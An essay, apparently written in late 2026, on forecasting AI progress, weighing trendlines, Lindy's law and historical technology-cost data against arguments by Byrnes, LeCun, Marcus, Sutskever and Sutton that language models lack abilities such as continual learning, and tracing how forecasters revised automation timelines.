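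Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and an unusually large training run. He also considered that progress might really have accelerated, either because models had learned general skills for long tasks or because AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Todd argued against AI-driven research as the explanation for the gains by estimating how much it could have sped up progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd thought the true figure was closer to 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Two months of work would then yield 2.4 months of progress instead of six. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but declined to publish the details.

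That secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing the old recipe with the new one at equal compute, or measuring whether the advantage grows with scale, which would be the most useful tests. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi argues that Mythos does not break the trend once one allows for its size, but that being able to make models larger again is in effect a break. If Anthropic did find out how to train a larger model usefully, it made increasing model size worthwhile again after the gains had stopped. This would be an important discovery, but it would count as a refinement in the sense used here because it extends an old curve.

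Results from later models ruled out some of the possibilities. Opus 4.7 had returned to the earlier trend, but it was less capable than Mythos, so its result didn't indicate what a successor the same size as Mythos would do. Todd had proposed watching whether Mythos could complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR estimated that it could complete tasks of about four hours at that rate, which was less than Todd expected but four times his figure for Opus 4.6.

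By November, Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the industry's trend and METR's findings at Anthropic had made it hard to explain the whole episode by chance or a single large training run. Catching up with rivals can't explain it either, because Fable 5.2 was ahead of the trend. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index later that month. Neither company has published its recipe, so it is unknown whether they used the same method.

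### When the trend and the methods come apart

An overall trend can speed up even if none of its components does. For example, in Todd's figures for AI companies' revenue, OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, while growth of the total rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Suppose that one company always grows 3.5-fold a year and the other always tenfold. When the faster one has a tenth of the revenue, the total grows 4.2-fold in the following year, and when it has 70%, the total grows 8-fold. Similarly, if a company that is improving faster overtakes the leader on a benchmark, the record begins to rise faster, although neither company has sped up. Faster growth in computing budgets can also steepen a trendline with no change of method.

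Conversely, a new method may leave the trendline straight if it arrives just as the gains from an older one run out, as in the staircase of overlapping S-curves. A benchmark may also measure something the method does little to improve, which is one possible reason Epoch AI found no break in WeirdML when reasoning models appeared.

Or the method may need time. Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, most of which developers spent scaling up. He expects the next paradigm to need much less time, since the computing power to train large models already exists. If he is right, the trendline might bend soon after the discovery, but a direct comparison with the old method could still reveal the new paradigm earlier.

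## Do language models lack something that only a new paradigm can supply?

Some well-known researchers think that language models lack an ability that larger models and more RL can't give them. If they are right, progress will eventually depend on a method that supplies it. Such an argument helps a forecaster only if it names tasks that models will keep failing. Results from 2026 let us check several of these predictions.

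### Learning that stops at release

Developers freeze a model's parameters, or weights, before releasing it. In use, the model can draw on its context window, the text it is currently processing, but it keeps nothing after the session unless someone saves notes for the next one. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as the model works, much as a person's brain changes over years in a job.

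Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating learners. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps, while a transformer is trained to predict the program's next move. When the transformer's training ends, its weights stay fixed. To go on imitating the program, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice because a transformer can only do what fits into passes through its fixed layers, although an imitator that could search every possible algorithm would eventually find the program's learning rule.

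Byrnes also proposes testing a model by training it on text that contains no linear algebra, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would fail on questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who hasn't understood matrix multiplication, so a reader has to learn the concepts in order. One pass through the model has a limited number of layers in which to build each concept on the last. He doesn't think written notes would help, because the model would read them with the same weights.

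A commenter on the post disputes that last step. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a chain of written steps has no fixed limit on depth, and RL could train a model to write explanations that suit its early layers. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so whatever the top layers have worked out has to fit into a few words before the model can build on it. The commenter agrees that current models would fail the test, but thinks further scaling might change that. Nobody has run the experiment, and it would be hard to do cleanly because matrices appear throughout physics, statistics and programming.

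### Substitutes for learning on the job

RL answers part of this argument. Models trained by RL can find solutions nobody showed them, and Byrnes himself counts AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, as a real learner. But RL on a language model also stops at release, so the objection about frozen weights remains. Byrnes asks readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence. He does believe that no change to the later training stages would produce real continual learning, but a reader on Astral Codex Ten points out that his post gives no argument for this.

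Alternatively, a model with a long enough context window may not need to change its weights to learn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks learning within the context may suffice, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. New employees often take six months to become productive, and perhaps a model could keep a record of six months of work in its context.

Older designs would need a lot of memory for this. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend* says Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. A million tokens would therefore take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights, and an agent that handled a million tokens a day for six months would need about 58 terabytes. Newer designs use much less, and an agent can look things up in its notes instead of keeping everything in context. During training,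 by contrast, Llama 3 70B stored about 0.075 bits per token, some 35 million times less. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suspects that this kind of compression lets people generalise from experience. If so, a longer record would be a poor substitute.

Developers could also retrain often. They already replace their models every couple of months, and readers on Astral Codex Ten suggest that this makes continual learning commercially unattractive. A company that let its copy of a model learn on the job would have to maintain a private version and start again at the next upgrade. Models may therefore lack this ability partly for commercial reasons. But retraining can use only what reaches the developer, and a firm may not want to share what its agents learn about its operations.

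Changing a model's weights while it is in use also has technical problems. New learning can overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting), and a network that has already learned a great deal can become worse at learning more (loss of plasticity). Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes experiments in which retraining only a network's output layers restored earlier skills fairly easily. This suggests that much of the knowledge had survived, and that forgetting may be a less fundamental obstacle than it looks.

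Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. In late November Patel still described basic learning abilities as missing. In February the company Sakana published a method in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to another network's weights. Byrnes told a reader that this did not meet his definition of continual learning, which requires new knowledge to build on earlier new knowledge for as long as the system runs.

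With a definition that strict, partial progress may never count. ImprintBench, the test in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, is more useful to a forecaster because it allows any mechanism, including weight updates, stored notes and long contexts. It tests whether a system can correct outdated beliefs, combine a new fact with older knowledge and recognise what it doesn't know. These abilities could improve gradually. During 2026, for example, models became much better at working out unfamiliar games within a single ARC-AGI-3 session, although they still lose what they learn about a game afterwards.

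### The physical world and learning from experience

LeCun objects that language models learn from descriptions of the world without contact with it. According to Dina, he argues that a child learns more by watching than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. Children born blind also learn to reason, so visual data alone can't explain the difference, but these children do act on the world and observe the results.

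*ARYA* (2026) summarises the alternative LeCun proposed in 2022. One part encodes what the system observes, a world model predicts what will happen next, and other parts propose actions and evaluate the predicted outcomes. The world model predicts abstract states instead of pixels, because a system that had to predict the movement of every leaf on a tree would waste most of its effort on irrelevant details.

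In The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun concedes that language models are becoming very good at code. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that they also excel at mathematics, which he regards as another field of predictable sequences. As evidence that language models still lack something, he pointed out that there are no robots that can do a task without being trained for it and no cars that can drive themselves in any location, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

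That gap is real, but it doesn't show that language models are the wrong starting point. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use a language model to predict the result of each possible click on a website before choosing one. These systems do much better than ones that simply react, but the survey also finds that such models are unreliable on tasks that need physical understanding. A useful test may come soon. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If those systems are adapted language models, LeCun's claim will look much weaker. If they depend mostly on models trained to predict video, it will look stronger. If they combine the two, both sides could claim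 success.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, recorded in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever argued more broadly that scaling existing training methods would no longer be enough because models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but would probably have a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

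Slow progress on computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and applications, fits his description. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel notes that a computer can easily check whether an online order went through, yet models have improved more slowly at computer use than at programming. He argues that this is because RL needs thousands of attempts from the same starting point. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon will block a thousand agents that practise on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites to get around this, but they can't rerun an election or a court case, and people learn from a handful of such experiences.

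Sutskever's claim about an age of research is harder to check. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, which fits the idea that research now matters more. But as far as outsiders can tell, that research improved language models rather than replacing them.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks it is a mistake to separate training from use at all. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is an approximation that needs constant correction from experience. On this view, systems trained on simulated environments and machine-written data will fail outside them. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" and considers catastrophic forgetting entirely curable.

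So far synthetic data has worked well where a computer can check it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how developers use models to write many mathematics problems, then keep the ones with verified answers. According to the same article, learning from few examples will probably need new paradigms. Sutton's argument is strongest for the kind of work Patel describes, where experience is scarce and nobody can build a faithful simulator.

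### What the mathematical proofs test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is therefore relevant to the common complaint that language models can only recombine familiar ideas in familiar ways.

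*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he chose the direction and Claude supplied dozens of steps that astonished him. He started from a simpler problem in which he had a way to combine two quite different ideas. An older argument for a related problem uses a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find in the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and worked out that the chain should have about √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge admits in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. So at least some of the new connections came from the model.

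This also counts against Byrnes's claim that existing models fail when their context holds a lot of interconnected material unlike anything in their training data. A proof that runs to 17 million lines must build on thousands of new intermediate results. But theta lifts were already an established concept, so Byrnes can still maintain that models are bad at inventing concepts and then thinking with them. Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields of mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports a gain of only about 50% in mathematical productivity, because AI is still bad at some parts of the job.

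LeCun once made a prediction that these proofs contradict more directly. In 2023 he argued that errors in language models must accumulate. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

For an even chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake, the error rate per token, e, would have to be below 0.007%. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice their errors and go back, which is why they can write long arguments that are correct.

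Marcus thinks language models lack symbols. He has argued for more than two decades that neural networks learn associations between examples, whereas a symbolic program stores a rule such as x + y and applies it to any numbers. He therefore expects networks on their own to remain unreliable on cases unlike their training data. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a symbolic checker.

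The Riemann proof used both Claude and the proof language Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Claude, which is statistical, with Lean, whose checker accepts only steps that follow from fixed axioms. Using them together resembles what Marcus recommends, but Lean only checked whether the steps were valid, and Claude and Alpöge had to find them. If a language model that uses an ordinary program as a tool counts as a hybrid, then Marcus is right about most current systems, but his view gives no reason to expect a new paradigm.

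| Who | What models should fail to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Master a new field from textbooks in the context window | Untested |
| Byrnes | Handle long work full of new, interrelated material | Failed in mathematics, where a computer can check each step |
| LeCun | Produce long answers without accumulating errors | Failed |
| LeCun | Learn physical tasks with as little practice as a person | Stands |
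| Marcus | Reason reliably without symbolic programs | Failed for olympiad mathematics; too vague if tools count |
| Sutskever | Generalise from experience as well as people do | Stands, but he named no threshold |
| Sutton | Learn well from synthetic data | Failed in mathematics and programming; open elsewhere |

Sutton also estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, which is too vague to test.

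### How Patel's forecast changed

Patel used to cite continual learning as a reason to expect slow progress, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In June 2025 he called it a huge bottleneck. He argued, in a summary reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that large companies made little use of language models because it was hard to get humanlike work out of them, not because the companies were stubborn. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that developers were paying a whole industry to build RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close, because such a system would pick up those skills on the job.

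The inference is weaker than it looks, because a developer that expected such a system in two years would still want a product to sell in the meantime. In the same essay, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He also expected diminishing returns. In a passage quoted by a reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand much less.

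By 13 November 2026 he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic had changed his mind, but he did not withdraw his earlier criticism. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded eleven days later, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still couldn't be his video editor. He now expects AI systems with narrow skills to do the research that removes such limits.

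So someone can now believe that models lack an ability and still expect them to gain it soon. The new forecast depends on whether AI research consists of problems whose answers a computer can check. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, thinks the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can improve without gaming it. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how fast a system masters a new video game. The first is a poor measure of learning on the job, though the second is better. Tests of continual learning itself, such as ImprintBench, are new, so automated researchers may make slower progress there than on problems with established measures.

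### Would a successor start where language models stop?

In an Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Alexander gives a different reason not to expect a long delay. He argues that leading laboratories won't risk a new method while scaling language models still improves results. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which scaling will continue from the same level and at the same rate. For this to happen, a workable proposal must already exist, the computing power built for language models must also suit the new method, and making the method work must take little time.

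The move to reasoning models supports his conclusion better than his account of how it happens. The ingredients were already available. Researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and in May 2023 OpenAI published work on rewarding correct steps in mathematics. The new stage of training used the same chips and pre-trained models. But OpenAI released o1 before the reports that Orion had disappointed, so it must have begun the research while larger models still looked promising, rather than waiting for scaling to fail.

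The length of the delay depends on where it is measured from. OpenAI announced o3 about six weeks after the Orion reports. But the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index barely rose for a year after GPT-4, which may reflect the gap between two methods. Progress was faster afterwards than before, so "the same rate" was too cautious in this case. One successful transition is weak evidence for a general rule, and this one was easy because RL could be added to existing models.

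Proposals for a larger change already exist. Investors have put $1.03 billion into LeCun's company while language models are still improving, and Sutton and Sutskever also have companies. *ARYA* describes DreamerV3, a system that learns partly by practising inside its own world model and mastered more than 150 tasks with one algorithm. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a version of LeCun's design that learns directly from pixels. But none of these systems has come close to language models at programming or mathematics, and The News reports that LeCun gave no date for his company's first world model.

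Computing power may also transfer less completely to a new paradigm. A developer now serves many customers from one copy of a model, which would be harder if each customer's copy had different weights. A method that learns from real events would have to wait for them. If each round of feedback takes six months, ten rounds in a row take five years, however many chips the developer owns.

Researchers can overlook a good combination of ideas even when their field is ready for it. Patel reports that Douglas thinks the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, because others had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, made it easier to train models in parallel and to connect distant parts of a text. With more researchers, and AI systems that are good at connecting ideas, a similar search might now take less time. Alexander's picture is most plausible if the missing ability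 can be added to a language model, as reasoning was. A replacement would first have to relearn what language models already do, and it could take years to catch up.

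## How should a forecaster weigh a trendline against the chance of new methods?

Nobody knows when a successor to today's methods will arrive or how long it would take to catch up with them. A forecaster still has to estimate the probability of a slowdown, and the simplest way uses only the age of the trend.

### Lindy's law as a formula

Suppose a forecaster comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend is T years old and will last L years in total, the share of its life that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least x more years if L is at least T + x, which means that the share is at most T/(T + x). The probability is therefore

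P(lasts x more years) = T / (T + x)

and it equals one half when x = T, which is Lindy's law.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T is 7 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. In his essay on new paradigms, also on Astral Codex Ten, he applies the same rule to discoveries. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within x years is x/(9 + x), which reaches 25% at three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning (2010), the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

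Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median in this formula. The average is infinite, because a few trends would last enormously long. The formula is the α = 1 case of the Pareto family he mentions, in which a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of (T/(T + x))^α of lasting at least x more. The average would be seven years if α were 2, and nothing known about AI favours one value over the other. Changing α from 1 to 2 raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 40%.

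### Which clock to use

The answer also depends on when the trend began. The table uses three possible starting points: the breakthrough of neural networks in image recognition (2012), GPT-2 (2019) and the first reasoning models (2024).

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 74% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
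| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 29% |

Alexander advises counting from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI places the latest change in 2024, so his rule gives even odds of another by the end of 2028, which could be a further acceleration. Counting from 2019 instead gives the odds that rapid progress of any kind will continue, and a forecaster can use both estimates without contradiction.

A less obvious choice is whether to measure the trend's age in calendar years or in compute. The formula gives no reason to prefer calendar years. Suppose the total compute that developers have ever used for training grows fourfold a year. They will then use as much in the next six months as they have used so far. If Lindy's law applies to compute, the trend has only even odds of lasting six months and a 6% chance of lasting two years.

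The formula also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment. In Alexander's example, a passer-by reads on a sign when a geyser last erupted, and their arrival has nothing to do with the eruptions. But people study the AI trend because it has recently been dramatic. If booms attract most attention shortly before they end, the formula overestimates how long the trend will last. If they attract most attention early, it underestimates this.

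Given these problems, Lindy's law is most useful for checking confident forecasts made without a stated reason. A 90% chance that progress will stop within a year is far from every calendar row in the table, so a forecaster who gives that number needs to explain why.

### When knowledge of causes should take over

A reason to expect a trend to slow has to identify something that is running out, estimate how much is left and explain why nothing will replace it. Hubbert could identify and estimate the limit for American oil, but shale eventually provided a replacement and overturned his forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that AI progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 because of RL's growing share of compute. Events can refute this prediction because it gives both a mechanism and a date. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the predicted period has another year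 to run.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, so he prefers to reason from the difficulty of the task. One of his examples is a 2016 list by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It mentioned none of the abilities that seemed most important nine years later, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics.

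Erdil then estimates the chance of finding the missing methods. The human brain shows that some learning algorithm can do everything people do, and evolution found it using at most about 10^45 operations. Researchers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. He assumes the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what they have already used and 10^45. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, a 20% chance, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He considers the resulting 10% too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

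Lindy's law applied to the same thousandfold increase would give a 99.9% chance of success. The large difference comes entirely from Erdil's assumption that the search could be as hard as it was for evolution. Reasoning from causes can therefore be as fragile as extrapolation when the important quantity is a guess. A forecaster should let it replace the trend when someone has measured that quantity, as developers can with their chip orders, and otherwise give it only modest weight.

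### How long can the flat stretches be?

If progress is a stack of S-curves, a new curve may not begin as soon as the last one flattens. AI research has been through two "AI winters", usually dated 1974–80 and 1987–2000, when funding and interest fell sharply. If the next flat stretch lasts as long as the second winter, a forecast of steady growth will be wrong for years, even if a new method eventually arrives.

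Defenders of extrapolation question whether the AI winters interrupted any measured trend. The winters are hard to see, for instance, on a chart of how well chess programs played. But faster chips helped chess programs even when AI was out of fashion, so the chart shows only that progress on some tasks can continue through a pause in research.

Their more general reply is that obstacles are easier to imagine than ways around them. A forecaster can describe exactly how developers will run out of text, but can't describe a method that nobody has invented. People who reason only from the known drivers of progress will therefore tend to predict slowdowns too early. This is a good argument for giving the bare trend some weight, but how much depends on how often such trends continue, and the examples are mixed. Anyone who extended Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about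 the following decade. World population has grown in nearly a straight line since its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, though it is often cited as a trend that continued despite doubts.

The chance of a stall is the chance that today's methods run out multiplied by the chance that no successor is ready. Suppose today's methods have a 40% chance of running out within two years. If an advance as large as reasoning models would be enough to replace them, Lindy's law gives even odds that one arrives by then, because the last such advance is two years old. The chance of a stall is then 20%. If the successor must be as large an advance as the transformer, the chance that one arrives in time is 18%, and the chance of a stall rises to 33%. This treats the two events as independent, although developers will presumably search harder for a successor once the old methods falter.

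Alexander expects new methods to arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Discoveries may get harder to make, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems now add to the research effort. This argument shortens the expected wait, but a long one is still possible.

### What the history of other technologies shows

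In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) measured how well simple trendlines predict the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past date, they fitted several formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened. The formulas included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls with the total quantity ever produced.

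Wright's law predicted slightly better, but the two were close because production had itself grown exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law has only a small advantage and finds that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. So we can't tell from the historical record whether progress depends on the passage of time or on effort, and the record is little help in predicting what would happen to AI if spending on compute stopped growing. Nagy and colleagues also tested a formula that combined both laws. It fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

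Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecast errors should grow. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change. A forecaster estimates it from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of the squared size of a typical shock, is

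(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from accumulating shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in estimating the trend. The two are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the data record, error in the trend contributes more uncertainty than the shocks do. This resembles Lindy's law, but it comes from a model that Farmer and Lafond could test.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could account for the excess by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year. They did not model breaks in the trends, but the data contained several, so the measured errors include the effect of those breaks. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there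 was some evidence that progress was slower than the trend implied.

The selection of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period, including nuclear power. This could have excluded technologies that improved for a while and then stalled, which are the cases that matter most here.

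Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable, with a typical yearly shock of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a rough comparison with AI, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days corresponds to a rate of 1.29 and a shock of about 1. With the six years of data available in early 2025, a one-year forecast would have a typical error of two doublings. The actual error was similar, as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.8 doublings above the long-run trend extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A two-year forecast made now would have a typical error of almost three doublings, or a factor of seven in either direction. This comparison extrapolates the relation well beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, and treats task length as if it were a cost.

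Longer histories made forecasts more accurate, at least up to 16 years. By that standard, a forecaster should fit the AI trend to data going back to 2019 or earlier. The error formula requires more than three yearly changes, so it can't be used on the data since 2024, which contain only two. Epoch AI's results, however, support using the newer data. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the current pace from the recent data and the uncertainty from the longer record.

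Other studies give no consistent reason to adjust a trendline up or down. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert judgement with extrapolation for six energy technologies. Both approaches tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Predicting the next breakthrough seems harder than extending a trend. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at predicting breakthrough technologies, and suggests watching for rapidly improving components instead.

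### Forecasts that needed revising

AI forecasters have had to revise their views in both directions. METR's May estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview was already above the low end of the range that Cotra had given in January for the end of 2026. METR couldn't tell from its tasks whether the model had also passed her median of 24 hours.

In March she had already replaced the extrapolation with an argument about how tasks can be divided. People can rarely split an hour's debugging among several colleagues, but they often split a project that takes months. If agents can do the same, a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might make progress on projects of any length, and the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. She guessed that it would exceed 100 hours by December. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar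 revision for software engineering (SWE). Its author did not change his forecast much when one pair of models beat his expectations, since some variation is normal, but he revised it substantially when their successors also beat his expectations.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its forecasts most publicly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay from 2027 to the 2030s. The change was smaller than that suggests, because 2027 was the scenario's most likely single year, which comes well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. Longterm Wiki summarises a correction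 in which the group said it had never been confident of 2027. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a new estimate of around 2030.

By April 2026 the direction had reversed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The next update also changed what the group extrapolated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and full automation at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.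 That date would be a year later if the current uplift is really 1.2, and six months earlier if the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff imply.

Forecasts based on revenue and on the time horizon gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, but he had chosen the inputs to all three forecasts, and according to the update, existing views may have influenced such choices.

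METR's report on Anthropic overturned this forecast within three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think that in 2027 a company will probably prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down.

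Lifland and colleagues reached this view in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the staff's own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its old model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but the median was later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

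Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates the acceleration of progress. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled in speed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since AI has not accelerated the growth of compute. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because easy discoveries have been used up. If the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year. The squaring depends on the assumption of equal weight. If researchers' work accounted for three quarters of the result instead of half, the same twofold to threefold gain would require a speed-up of only 2.5 to 4.3 times.

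| Forecast | What it extended | What it modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon | Nothing further |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Time horizon | Effect of automation on research |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Uplift, revenue and time horizon | The same, plus the time needed to retrain models |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Research taste, uplift and Anthropic's level of automation | Versions of the earlier model that match METR's estimate |
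| Cotra, November 2026 | The acceleration of progress | Shares of labour and compute in research |

Most of the November forecasts rely on the same company and the same heavily redacted report by METR, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and notes that Cotra wants more and better evidence. When someone reports an outcome that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR's range for the overall speed-up starts at 1.3, so the forecasters should have moved towards its central estimate without treating it as established.

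The record of 2026 supports raising the chance of rapid progress on measurable tasks, but it is weaker evidence that an acceleration only about a year old will continue. The same forecasts can also look as if they underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating progress in practice. Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI.

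### Putting the possibilities together

A forecaster can assign probabilities to both a continuing trend and a plateau. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months, and she gives a 70% chance that this continues, a 20% chance that growth falls to half that rate and a 10% chance that it stops. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to those from Lindy's law, which gives a one-in-three chance that the pace set in 2024 changes in the coming year and a one-in-eight chance that the growth since 2019 ends in that time.

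If the horizon is now 16 hours, in two years it would be about 1,000 hours if the trend continues, 128 hours if growth slows to half that rate, and still 16 hours if growth stops. The trendline gives both the most likely outcome and the median, but there is a 30% chance that the horizon will be 128 hours or less. The other 70% already includes breakthroughs of the usual size and frequency.

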